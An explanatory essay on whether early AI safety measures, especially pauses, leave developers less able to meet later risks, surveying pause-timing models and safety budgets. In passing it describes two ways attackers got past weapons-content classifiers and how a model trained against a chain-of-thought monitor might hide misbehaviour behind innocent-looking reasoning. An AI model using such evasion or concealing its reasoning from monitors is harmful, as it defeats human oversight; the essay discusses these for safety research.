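# Do early AI safety measures leave a developer less able to meet later risks?

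## What a developer can use up by acting early

Developers of the most capable AI models take safety measures at many points in a model's life. They test it for dangerous abilities, filter out requests for help with weapons, read its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, restrict who may use it, and sometimes delay training or release. These measures use money or computing power, make the model less useful to customers, or give rivals time to catch up. Many researchers expect the risks to grow as models become more capable. A developer that uses up resources or its lead over rivals to make today's models safer may have less left when a worse danger arrives.

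This worry is plainest in arguments about a pause, meaning a halt to the training of more capable models. Tom Davidson, a researcher who writes on AI risk, normally thinks of the world as having "limited chips to spend on pausing" and asks when to use them. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, describes the same idea as an implicit stock of "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, and rejects it. Grace thinks a first pause would build the machinery for a second and show doubters that pausing is possible. Davidson grants that a pause today might make another more likely, but fears it would make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. Davidson thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have achieved almost nothing useful.

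The claim examined here is that strong safety measures of any kind, not only pauses, leave a developer less able to meet later risks if taken early. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the measure uses up.

### Five things that can run down

The most obvious thing a developer can use up is its lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. A company six months ahead can slow down for safety by up to six months without falling behind, which people in the field call "burning the lead". Leads are short. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a 2026 plan for making advanced AI safe, which assumes that competitors will overtake the leading company within one to twelve months if it stops. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a "surgical pause" that saves the whole lead for the period just before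 dangerous AI, when researchers have the most advanced models to experiment on. He warns that nobody may know when that period has begun or how large the lead is.

A safety budget is the total time, money or usefulness that a developer will give up for safety. The developer's lead over its competitors limits this budget but does not determine it, since a company a year ahead may be willing to give up only a week.

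Developers and their staff lose credibility when they raise an alarm or impose a restriction and the danger does not appear. People inside and outside the company are then more sceptical of the next warning.

Early action can also reduce a developer's freedom to choose. A pre-commitment is a promise meant to bind a later choice, including one the developer may then wish to avoid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause under certain conditions and dropped the promise in 2026. Measures can bind a developer even without a promise. In the debate that Alexander summarises, Matthew Barnett warned that a short pause might be hard to end, citing temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

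Some safety checks work only while developers keep them out of training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text, the chain of thought, can reveal an intention to cheat or deceive. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a joint statement by researchers from several leading companies and institutes, calls the chance to read it a unique opportunity for safety. If a developer trains a model to produce reasoning that a monitor does not flag, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving and learn to write innocent-looking reasoning. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) advises caution about using a monitor as a training signal. A developer may be able to restore the check. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) studied three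 models whose chains of thought had become less informative to a monitor, and found that further training recovered most or all of what the monitor had lost.

### Measures that get cheaper

A developer that pauses for a week uses up a week of its lead over competitors, and it can't spend that week again on a later risk. It can keep using a filter or a test procedure once it has built one, often at lower cost than the first time.

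Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how far the burden of a safety measure can fall. These filters are AI models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the filters added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then attacked the filters and found two ways to get past them, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful request across a harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in riddles and code words that made no sense without the question.

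The researchers' first repair, a filter that read each answer together with its question, used about 50 percent more computation than the old pair of filters. They put a smaller filter in front, which sent about a tenth of the traffic on to the larger one, and later replaced the smaller filter with a probe that reuses computations the model has already done. The finished system used one fortieth as much computation as the first repair and flagged 0.05 percent of traffic. If those ratios apply to the old pair's overhead, the finished system adds a little under one percent to the computation needed to run the model.

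Early action should not get credit for all of that saving. Some of it came from newer underlying models and a better-engineered pipeline, and a developer that had waited could have had at least the newer models. But Anthropic could not have learned how attackers get round a filter without first having one for them to attack.

A developer can also get more from its safety budget by choosing where to spend it. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) argues that expensive safeguards may deliver much or most of their benefit if developers reserve them for the fewer than one percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. That would weaken the usual objection that a company spending heavily on safety for every task will lose to one that does not.

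### Ten weeks of delay

Suppose a developer can bear ten weeks of delay in total. It uses four now on a danger it takes seriously, which leaves six. If a later danger requires eight weeks of delay, the developer will be two weeks short. Without the early delay, it could have delayed for the full eight.

The early delay may have done some good for the later problem. Staff may have finished tests that they would otherwise have had to run later, or learned how to stop and restart a training run without losing work. Write *B* for the total budget, *e* for the early delay, *n* for the later need, and *r* for the weeks by which early action reduces that need. The developer can meet the later danger if

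*e* + *n* − *r* ≤ *B*.

With the numbers above, *r* must be at least two. It need not be four, because two of the ten weeks were going spare.

The result depends on *n*, the number of weeks the later danger needs, which nobody knows in advance. If it needs six weeks or fewer, the developer still has enough time after the early delay. If it needs twelve, the developer falls short either way, by two weeks if it waited and by six if it acted early and gained nothing from doing so.

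Davidson suggests that a pause would be perhaps ten times as beneficial once AI systems can do much of the research that the pause is meant to allow time for. Taken literally, that makes four early weeks worth less than half a week later on, well short of the two weeks the example requires. But Davidson offered the figure tentatively, when comparing international pauses. It also measures the research done during a pause and leaves out practice in pausing, which a developer can get only by doing it.

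The ten weeks may not be fixed either. Early action could raise the total by *g* weeks if staff, investors or governments see a delay work and will accept another. The developer then needs *r* + *g* to be at least two. If the early delay goes badly, *g* is negative. Gan formally models a similar problem, whether to pause early or late with a twelve-month lead.

Zach Stein-Perlman writes in *Slowing AI: Crunch time* that a leading company faces a trade-off between gaining time now and gaining it later, because any lead it uses up now will be unavailable later. Stein-Perlman sees largely no such trade-off for efforts to slow AI in general, because policies that slow dangerous AI would mostly make similar policies more likely in future.

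The two answers are compatible because a measure can slow AI without using up anyone's lead. In Stein-Perlman's examples, a temporary ban on the largest training runs would shrink the leaders' lead by holding them back while smaller companies caught up. A rise in the price of computing power would slow everyone by about the same amount, and slowing the spread of ideas between companies would increase the lead by holding back the followers most. Stein-Perlman therefore advises anyone who wants to slow AI now to try to preserve the lead, because time just before dangerous AI arrives is probably worth more than time now. By then, the models can help with safety research, and people can see more clearly what they are dealing with.

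The claim that one slowdown makes the next more likely is the weaker half of this argument. Stein-Perlman asserts it without supporting it, and Grace mostly does the same. One reader of Grace's post offered the Covid-19 pandemic as a counterexample, with the impression that lockdowns had left the public less willing to accept such measures again. Another replied that a pause in AI research would barely disturb most people's lives, so it might not cause the same backlash. A third thought that a pause called while the immediate risk was low could backfire, especially if one country paused alone and China caught up, and put the chance that an early pause helps a later one at about 50%. None of them had data, and about 50% seems fair when the argument rests on analogy.

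### Whether there is one fund at all

The ten-week example assumes that a developer has a single stock of tolerance for delay and uses it for whatever matters most. Buck Shlegeris examines that assumption in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. The organisation studies AI control, meaning ways to prevent harm from AI systems that nobody can fully trust.

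In Shlegeris's model, a developer trades usefulness for safety but will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. We can express this loss as a slowdown. For example, a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all of the developer's work by 20 percent would. People who want more safety can invent measures that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to accept a greater loss.

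The model fits what Shlegeris calls a rushed reasonable developer, a company that shares the safety advocate's beliefs but has a competitor a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous to let that competitor catch up. Such a company adopts the most effective measures first and stops when its budget runs out. The model can also fit a company that cares much less about the risk, if the people pressing it know what they want. If valuable employees can threaten to quit, management may concede changes up to some total limit and let the employees pick which ones. If management concedes four weeks in spring, the employees can then ask for four fewer weeks in autumn.

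The simple bargain no longer applies when the pressure comes from outsiders with other beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to quiet public criticism will choose whatever quiets it most easily. One that answers to external risk assessors will work on the points they can justify to their own audience, and one that answers to a statute will do what it lists. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the simple bargain.

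A company in that position has no general reserve of effort for an early measure to use up. If it adopted a filter to satisfy a regulator, dropping the filter would not free the same amount of effort for a better safeguard next year. The early measure might even help, by giving the regulator something to enforce. It might also do harm, if the company points to the filter as proof that it has done enough. For such cases, Shlegeris advises asking of each measure whether it is politically feasible, which depends only partly on how much it would burden the company.

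### Waiting for better evidence

A developer that saves its resources for later has to judge when to use them, usually on poor evidence. The sociologist of technology David Collingridge described the general problem: people cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is young and easy to change, and by the time they can see them, changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this problem to AI.

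For most risks, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind favour a strategy of "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches what goes wrong and then tightens the rules. They argue that the harm from premature safeguards can outweigh the benefits, and cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits with no loss of safety. The strategy fails for harms so severe that even the first must be prevented. The developer then has to act on limited evidence and is more likely to prepare for the wrong thing, a problem they call the evidence dilemma.

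Their answer is to sort severe risks by how foreseeable they are. If researchers can already see how a dangerous capability would arise, they should work on safeguards now. If the danger depends on capabilities that are not yet on the horizon, they should defer that work, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how the capability arose, and the worry may turn out to be unfounded. In 2025 they deferred work on AI systems that edit their own internal parameters and on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in general.

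The case for deferring holds only if capabilities grow without large sudden jumps and safety research speeds up along with everything else. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems doing AI research could produce new capabilities before anyone had worked out how to handle them. Their argument supports deferring work only on remote risks, and most of their own programme addresses foreseeable ones.

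Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat AI, together with the networks and institutions around it, as a complex system, in which many interacting parts can turn a small fault into a cascade. They argue that in such a system the harm from delay tends to multiply, while the burden of acting early tends only to add up. For instance, a harm that doubles every week is sixteen times as large after four weeks, whereas four weeks of an extra safeguard are four times as burdensome as one. Border closures in a pandemic similarly do most good before anyone has full information and may do little once the disease has spread. Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time even as the evidence improves, and that regulators should sometimes act on interim test results.

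Kolt and colleagues write for regulators, who have no lead over competitors to lose. What a developer loses by acting early may not simply add up in the way they describe, since four weeks of lead used now could be the four weeks it needs later to stop a cascade. Their argument is strongest for measures that leave the lead nearly intact, such as a filter or a restriction on one dangerous use, and for AI systems with many connections to other systems. They expect less severe risk from AI in closed settings.

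Several developers have tried to decide in advance when to act by adopting a staged safety policy, a written document that requires stronger safeguards as models reach set levels of capability. The level, test result or event that brings a safeguard into force is its trigger. Google DeepMind's version, the Frontier Safety Framework, works roughly as follows. The company describes how someone could cause severe harm with a model, sets a threshold at the level of capability that makes this possible, and ties the threshold to a score on a set of test tasks. If a model scores lower, the company argues that it cannot cause the harm and needs no special safeguard. The company also forecasts when a model will reach the threshold, so that staff can prepare the safeguard in time. The developer uses some resources early to prepare the safeguard, but puts off the larger amount needed to use it. If the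 tests understate what a model can do, the trigger comes too late, and if the developer sets the threshold too low, it still uses those resources early.

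## A twelve-month lead: Gan's model of pausing early or late

A developer with a year's lead can use it to pause at any point on the way to more dangerous models, and a trigger for one safeguard does not determine which point is best. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that can reach each new level of capability up to twelve months late, and calculates when a twelve-month pause would most reduce the chance of catastrophe.

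### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The model's scenario comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote the AI 2040 plan. The group offers the US government four options and would start with the easiest.

The easiest option is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training stronger models. A looser rule would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the companies must publish. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would have to publish the results, and competitors could use them. Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could bar companies from using an AI model in their own research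 until perhaps nine months after it finished training.

The last option is to cap risk directly. Outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would hold it below a set limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers this the best system if someone can run it well. But it expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use such subjective judgments against a company it disliked.

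The AI Futures Project would rather slow development late than early. A fixed limit on research compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group, like Stein-Perlman, wants that time later, when going too fast is most dangerous. It still recommends some moderate slowing now, for practice. Its members disagree about whether aggressive slowing today would be clearly good or only neutral to weakly good. They accept that early slowing would, on a naive view, shrink the American lead over China. But if American companies protect their models poorly now and are improving, going slower leaves China less to steal in the meantime. A government that plans to slow development later may also change its mind, or may not agree that the danger has arrived until a worse one already has.

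Gan takes the numbers from the group's worked example. It covers the period from the Automated Coder, an AI system that can fully automate software engineering, to an AI system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap on risk lowers that chance to about 40 percent. China is four to eight months behind, but it would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The group gave the figures for speed and risk "for the sake of example".

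An "early" pause in the model therefore means one at the start of these 18 months. The pause shortly after GPT-4 that Davidson thought nearly useless would have come years earlier.

### Compute, knowledge and hazard

In the model, a developer at full speed uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months regardless of how it is used.

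Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the scenario, and *F*′ is the rate at which it grows. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles that rate. Better models also do research faster, so the last model in the scenario makes ten times as much progress as the first with the same compute. Capability takes 15.1 months to reach 0.5 and less than three more to reach 1.

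Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the dangers of every later model. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, enough to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns because, at that share, half of the learning comes from staff working with models already in use and needs no additional compute, while the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the developer moves all its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, it learns only 2.74 times as fast.

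The hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet, is then

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*).

The term *h*(*F*) is the hazard of operating a model at capability *F*. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions. The term *k*(*F*) × *F*′ is the hazard of each advance, which comes from training a stronger model with properties not yet known. The factor e^(−*S*) reduces both hazards as knowledge grows.

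In this model, going slower does not by itself make an advance safer. If the developer takes twice as long over the same gain in capability, the hazard of advancing is half as high per month but lasts twice as many months, and the hazard of operating the models also lasts longer. Delay is worthwhile only if what the developer learns in the extra time, or the growth of its compute, makes up for that added operating hazard.

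The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard summed over the whole period, so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Gan assumes that three quarters of *H* comes from the second half of the capability range, which at full speed means the last three months. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, a rate that would give about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

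### What a month of waiting is worth

Suppose the developer pauses briefly and then carries on exactly as it would have done. During the pause it makes no advances, so the only danger is the model it already has. This hazard of waiting is *w* = *h*(*F*) × e^(−*S*) per month. The developer also gains *m* units of knowledge per month, which lower all later hazard by roughly the fraction *m*. If *A* is the total hazard still ahead, a month of learning saves about *m* × *A*. The value of a month's pause is the saving minus the hazard of waiting:

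value = *mA* − *w*.

At the start, that is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A twelve-month pause saves less than twelve times this amount, because each month of learning leaves less hazard for the next one to remove. In the exact formula, a pause of *d* months counts as (1 − e^(−*md*))/*m* months, or 7.48 for a year. The saving is therefore 7.48 × 0.117, or 0.875. Total hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent.

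The fall to 40 percent is an input to the model, because Gan chose the figure of 0.086 so that a twelve-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, would produce the AI Futures Project's 40 percent. But the group's figure was for a cap on risk. When Gan simulates a cap that also uses exactly twelve months of lead, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 64.5 percent. If the group's 40 percent is right, either safety research is more productive than the model assumes, or assessors reduce risk in ways other than slowing development, such as by making a company withdraw a model that misbehaves.

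The model's formulas also give the value of a month's pause at later dates, with safety research at its usual share:

| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Hazard of waiting (*w*) | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of pausing turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the developer moves its research compute into safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, as in the simplest of the four options, the value turns negative at month 14.8.

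In Gan's model, a month's pause at month 12 still has three quarters of the benefit of one at the start, but a pause at month 16 does harm. A developer that knows exactly where it stands could wait most of a year and lose only a modest part of the benefit, but one that misjudges its position by a few months could lose all of it. This strengthens Alexander's warning about timing a surgical pause.

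### A year's pause, now or later

A developer might still prefer to wait, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a twelve-month pause in which the developer moves its research compute into safety. The developer then follows the rest of its original path a year late. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row of the results, and reductions from that figure are in percentage points.

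| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best start | Fall if the pause starts at once | Fall from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

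Starting the pause at once is best in the first two rows and within 0.03 points of the best in the third. The falls are larger than the 35-point fall in the earlier calculation because the developer learns more than twice as fast during this pause.

If all knowledge lasts, a year of learning at the start removes 89 percent of the hazard that follows. Waiting until research is more productive can reduce the hazard only a little further, and it leaves the developer unprotected against the earlier risks. If half the knowledge fades by the end, the same year removes only 67 percent of the final model's hazard, so more productive research later can reduce that hazard by more.

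By month 9.2, capability has covered only 18 percent of its range. In the fourth row, safety research is by then 22 percent more productive than at the start. Capability also has less left to change, so about 14 percent more of the new knowledge remains usable. Together, these effects give the developer 39 percent more usable knowledge at every later stage, enough to remove 79 percent of the final model's hazard. The developer loses little by waiting, because only about 6 percent of the total hazard in the baseline scenario comes before month 9.2.

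But a developer would have to be fairly sure it was in the fourth row before waiting until month 9.2. If it waits that long and the first row turns out to be true, the model's formulas give a 24 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 15 percent. That increase is about three times the reduction of roughly three points that waiting brings if the fourth row is true. If those were the only two possibilities, the developer should wait only if it put the chance of the fourth row at roughly three quarters or more.

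The case for waiting is stronger if the whole period lasts 36 months instead of 18. An immediate pause is still best if all knowledge lasts. If half of it fades, the best time to start moves to month 21.3, for a gain of about one percentage point. If research also becomes three times as productive, the best time to start is month 26.1, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 50.0 percentage points instead of 43.8.

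Gan also proves that, for this kind of pause and with no cap on monthly hazard, the developer should use either all of its lead or none of it, because a pause of intermediate length is never strictly best. That result depends on the developer facing one danger whose course it knows in advance. The model can therefore support using a whole lead early against a danger the developer foresees. Unlike the ten-week example, though, it includes no later danger of unknown size, so keeping some months back for a surprise has no value in the model.

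### Why a late pause can break a promise

A regulator may want to limit the hazard in each month as well as the total. The scenario's ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. A developer going at full speed passes that level after 13.1 months. Pausing in month 14 may still lower the total hazard, but the developer has already exposed people to more danger than the ceiling allowed, and nothing it learns later can undo that.

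An early pause can also lead a developer to exceed the ceiling if the knowledge gained from it does not last until the most dangerous models arrive. Under the fourth row's assumptions and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a twelve-month pause keeps the developer under the ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the pause starts earlier, too little of its protection lasts to the end, and if it starts later, the developer has already exceeded the ceiling. Within that window, starting at month 13.5 lowers the chance of catastrophe the most, by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the best start without a ceiling. Under the scenario's own ceiling, no twelve-month pause of this kind works, and a pause that started immediately would have to last 35.5 months.

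Gan's answer to the tighter ceiling is a policy called learn-then-replay. For twelve months the developer puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. By the end of the year its compute has quadrupled, so one eighth of the new total equals the half it would have used for capability research at the start. With that eighth it can follow its original development path one year late. It puts the other seven eighths into safety research.

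This plan keeps the hazard under the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at 0.69 times the fitted value and 2 percent at the fitted value itself. Customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. A company seems very unlikely to choose this unless forced to. In another version, the developer learns for 7.5 months and then gives customers 38.9 percent of its compute. Customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but the chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity is 8 percent.

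No policy can stay under the ceiling and within the twelve-month limit on delay if the productivity of safety research falls below 0.57 of its fitted value. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the developer must halve that hazard 5.8 times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or 17.2 months in all. At 0.57 of that productivity, the halvings would take the full 30 months available, even if the developer did nothing but safety research.

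Learn-then-replay uses the entire lead at the earliest possible date. In exchange, the developer gains knowledge, which reduces the later need as *r* did in the ten-week example. If half of that knowledge fades as capability grows, the policy works only if safety research is at least 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, so it fails at the fitted value.

### Rivals and disobedient developers

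China's only role in the main model is to catch up after twelve months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes twelve months to close the six-month gap. A leader that slows down without stopping may stay ahead, but its lead shrinks, which reduces how long it could safely stop later. Of all the models' results, this gives the clearest support for the worry that acting early leaves fewer options later.

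The follower also changes which delays are worthwhile. If both countries race, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone, with research compute moved into safety, lowers it to 29 percent, assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes. A ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97 percent, and requiring companies to use older models for research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules make the leader's models safer, but they slow the leader late in the period. The follower, whose safety research is half as productive, then catches up while models are most dangerous. This result counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing late, at least when only one country does it.

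The main model also assumes that the developer follows the rule. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks at three competing developers who choose their own speed. If a rule bound all three and served their joint interest, they would accept another month of delay if it removed 0.0025 of total hazard. A racing developer accepts the month only if it removes 0.083, about 33 times as much, because the developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds and arriving sooner improves its chance of dominating the market.

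If one of the three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if the same restriction applied to every developer. To get this smaller reduction, the developer acting alone uses up its lead and gives up its commercial position.

The developer can lower the chance of catastrophe without using any of its lead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), it moves compute from serving customers to safety research, concentrating the extra research early in the 18-month period. Every new level of capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the service value they would have received over the period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. A year's pause lowers the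 chance further but uses the whole lead.

### If the risk is lower than 75 percent

Many people would reject the starting figure. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. These estimates do not measure quite the same thing as the model's figure, which assumes that developers go through the dangerous period at full speed.

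The results about timing hold if the total hazard is smaller and nothing else changes, because the hazard still ahead and the hazard of waiting shrink in the same proportion. The best starting dates stay the same, and the value of a month still turns negative at month 15.9. Gan reran the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent and found the same limits on safety productivity, 0.57 and 0.69. These limits hold only if the regulator lowers the ceiling as the estimate falls, from 0.0492 a month at 75 percent to 0.0018 at 5 percent.

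The pause reduces risk by less when the starting risk is lower. An immediate year-long pause with extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if that chance starts at 75 percent. By the same formulas, the reduction is about 22 points from 25 percent and a little over 4 points from 5 percent. The developer uses twelve months of lead in each case. A lower estimate of risk does not change the best date for a pause, but it weakens the case for pausing, especially if the developer may need the lead for something else.

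Competition would also be somewhat easier to restrain. At 25 percent, a racing developer accepts a month's delay if it removes 0.017 of total hazard, about seven times the reduction the common rule requires. Diverting compute from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent.

### Safety productivity

The model depends most on how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. An early pause with extra safety research does fairly well even if the model's figure is much too high. Gan tried ten versions of how safety research might work, keeping the 75 percent starting point and adjusting each policy to use twelve months of lead. The pause lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 21 points when research was a quarter as productive and by 35 when it was half as productive. The effect of a ceiling on monthly risk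 ranged from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase. When research is weak, a developer under a ceiling has to go slowly for so long that the small monthly risks can add up to more than the larger risks of a few faster months.

If safety research achieves nothing, the scenario's version of minimum compute shares raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because it permanently cuts the developer's capability research. A year's pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer then gets through the dangerous levels faster. The same pause at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

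The benefit of catching up quickly depends on the model's assumption that an advance made twice as fast is exactly twice as dangerous per month. Many people who worry about pauses would dispute this. If the danger rises more steeply than speed, a developer that restarts with a large stock of unused compute could lose what it gained by pausing.

The comparison between early and late pauses depends on how quickly safety research improves as AI systems do. Gan tests a threefold improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, and Davidson tentatively estimated that the value of a pause would rise tenfold. Some of that rise may come before the Automated Coder, which is where Gan's model starts. If most of it comes afterwards, it is well outside the range that the model covers.

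## Bostrom's case for pausing after the capability arrives

Gan's scenario ends when an AI system outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Bostrom (2026) thinks a pause is most valuable at about that point, when a developer has the dangerous system but has not yet released it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. If that is right, a developer that slows down now uses up its lead at a time when each month of delay achieves little.

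### A burst of safety progress

In what Bostrom calls Phase 1, before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over. They don't know which algorithms the final system will use, so their progress is moderate. In Phase 2, they have the real system and can run it in a confined setting, look for the ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

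Bostrom quantifies this in eight scenarios, one of which is shown in the table. "Risk" means the chance that launching the system at that moment would end in catastrophe. The last column follows from the yearly rates.

| Stage | Length | Fall in remaining risk per year | Fall over the whole stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| Phase 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
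| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| Phase 2d | No end | 2% | |

At these rates, 3.6 months of work removes 30 percent of the remaining risk just after AGI arrives, but only 1.5 percent before it arrives. A developer that could delay only once, for that long, would gain about twenty times as much by delaying just after AGI arrives than by delaying before. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

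Bostrom's model has no rival developers. Delay does harm because people go on dying of other causes. They have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 percent die each year. Suppose AGI is already available and launching it at once would carry a 50 percent risk of failure. After 1.3 years, the two fast stages of safety work are over and the risk is 26 percent. Another year of work would lower the risk by 1.3 percentage points. But in that year 2.5 percent of people would die who would otherwise have had a 74 percent chance of seeing a successful launch. That is a loss of about 1.8 points, which is more than the gain, so it is better to launch. Bostrom's full calculation, which discounts later years and gives less weight to each extra year of a very long life, also puts the best pause at 1.3 years.

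The best pause is also 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 percent, and 3.6 months if it is 5 percent. If death rates doubled once AGI existed, perhaps because weaker AI systems had spread the means to make biological weapons, the best pause at a 20 percent starting risk would shrink to 6.6 months.

### When it helps to hurry

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can shorten Phase 1. These are the results for the scenario above, with dates counted from the start of Phase 1:

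| Risk at the start | Best pause if AGI arrives in year 5 | Launch date with that pause | Best launch date if AGI can come sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 5.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 5.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is best to skip Phase 1 and then pause for 1.3 years. At the scenario's rates, this raises the risk at launch from 20 to 26 percent, but it brings the launch forward by five years, during which about 12 percent of people would have died. The average person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 68 to 72 percent. If the starting risk is 80 percent or higher, the slow progress of Phase 1 is worth waiting for.

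Bostrom doubts that anyone can change AGI's arrival date by much, because it depends on how hard AGI is to build and how heavily competing companies invest. Company leaders may have more control over the pause. Bostrom finds the option of a leading developer using up its lead by pausing relatively attractive, since this needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear by then, the competitor may agree to pause too.

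But Bostrom estimates current leads at a few months. A four-month lead would cover the burst in Phase 2a but almost none of the productive year that follows. A developer that had already used up its lead would have to choose between launching without that safety work and letting a rival launch first.

### A rule instead of a date

A further version of the model drops the assumption that the people deciding know how dangerous the system is. When AGI arrives, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Developers can test the system, and a system with risk *r* fails a test with probability *r*.

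A passed test makes the low levels more likely, in proportion to 1 − *r*, and a failed test makes the high levels more likely, in proportion to *r*:

| True risk | Probability before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 28.3% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 27.1% |
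| 99% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

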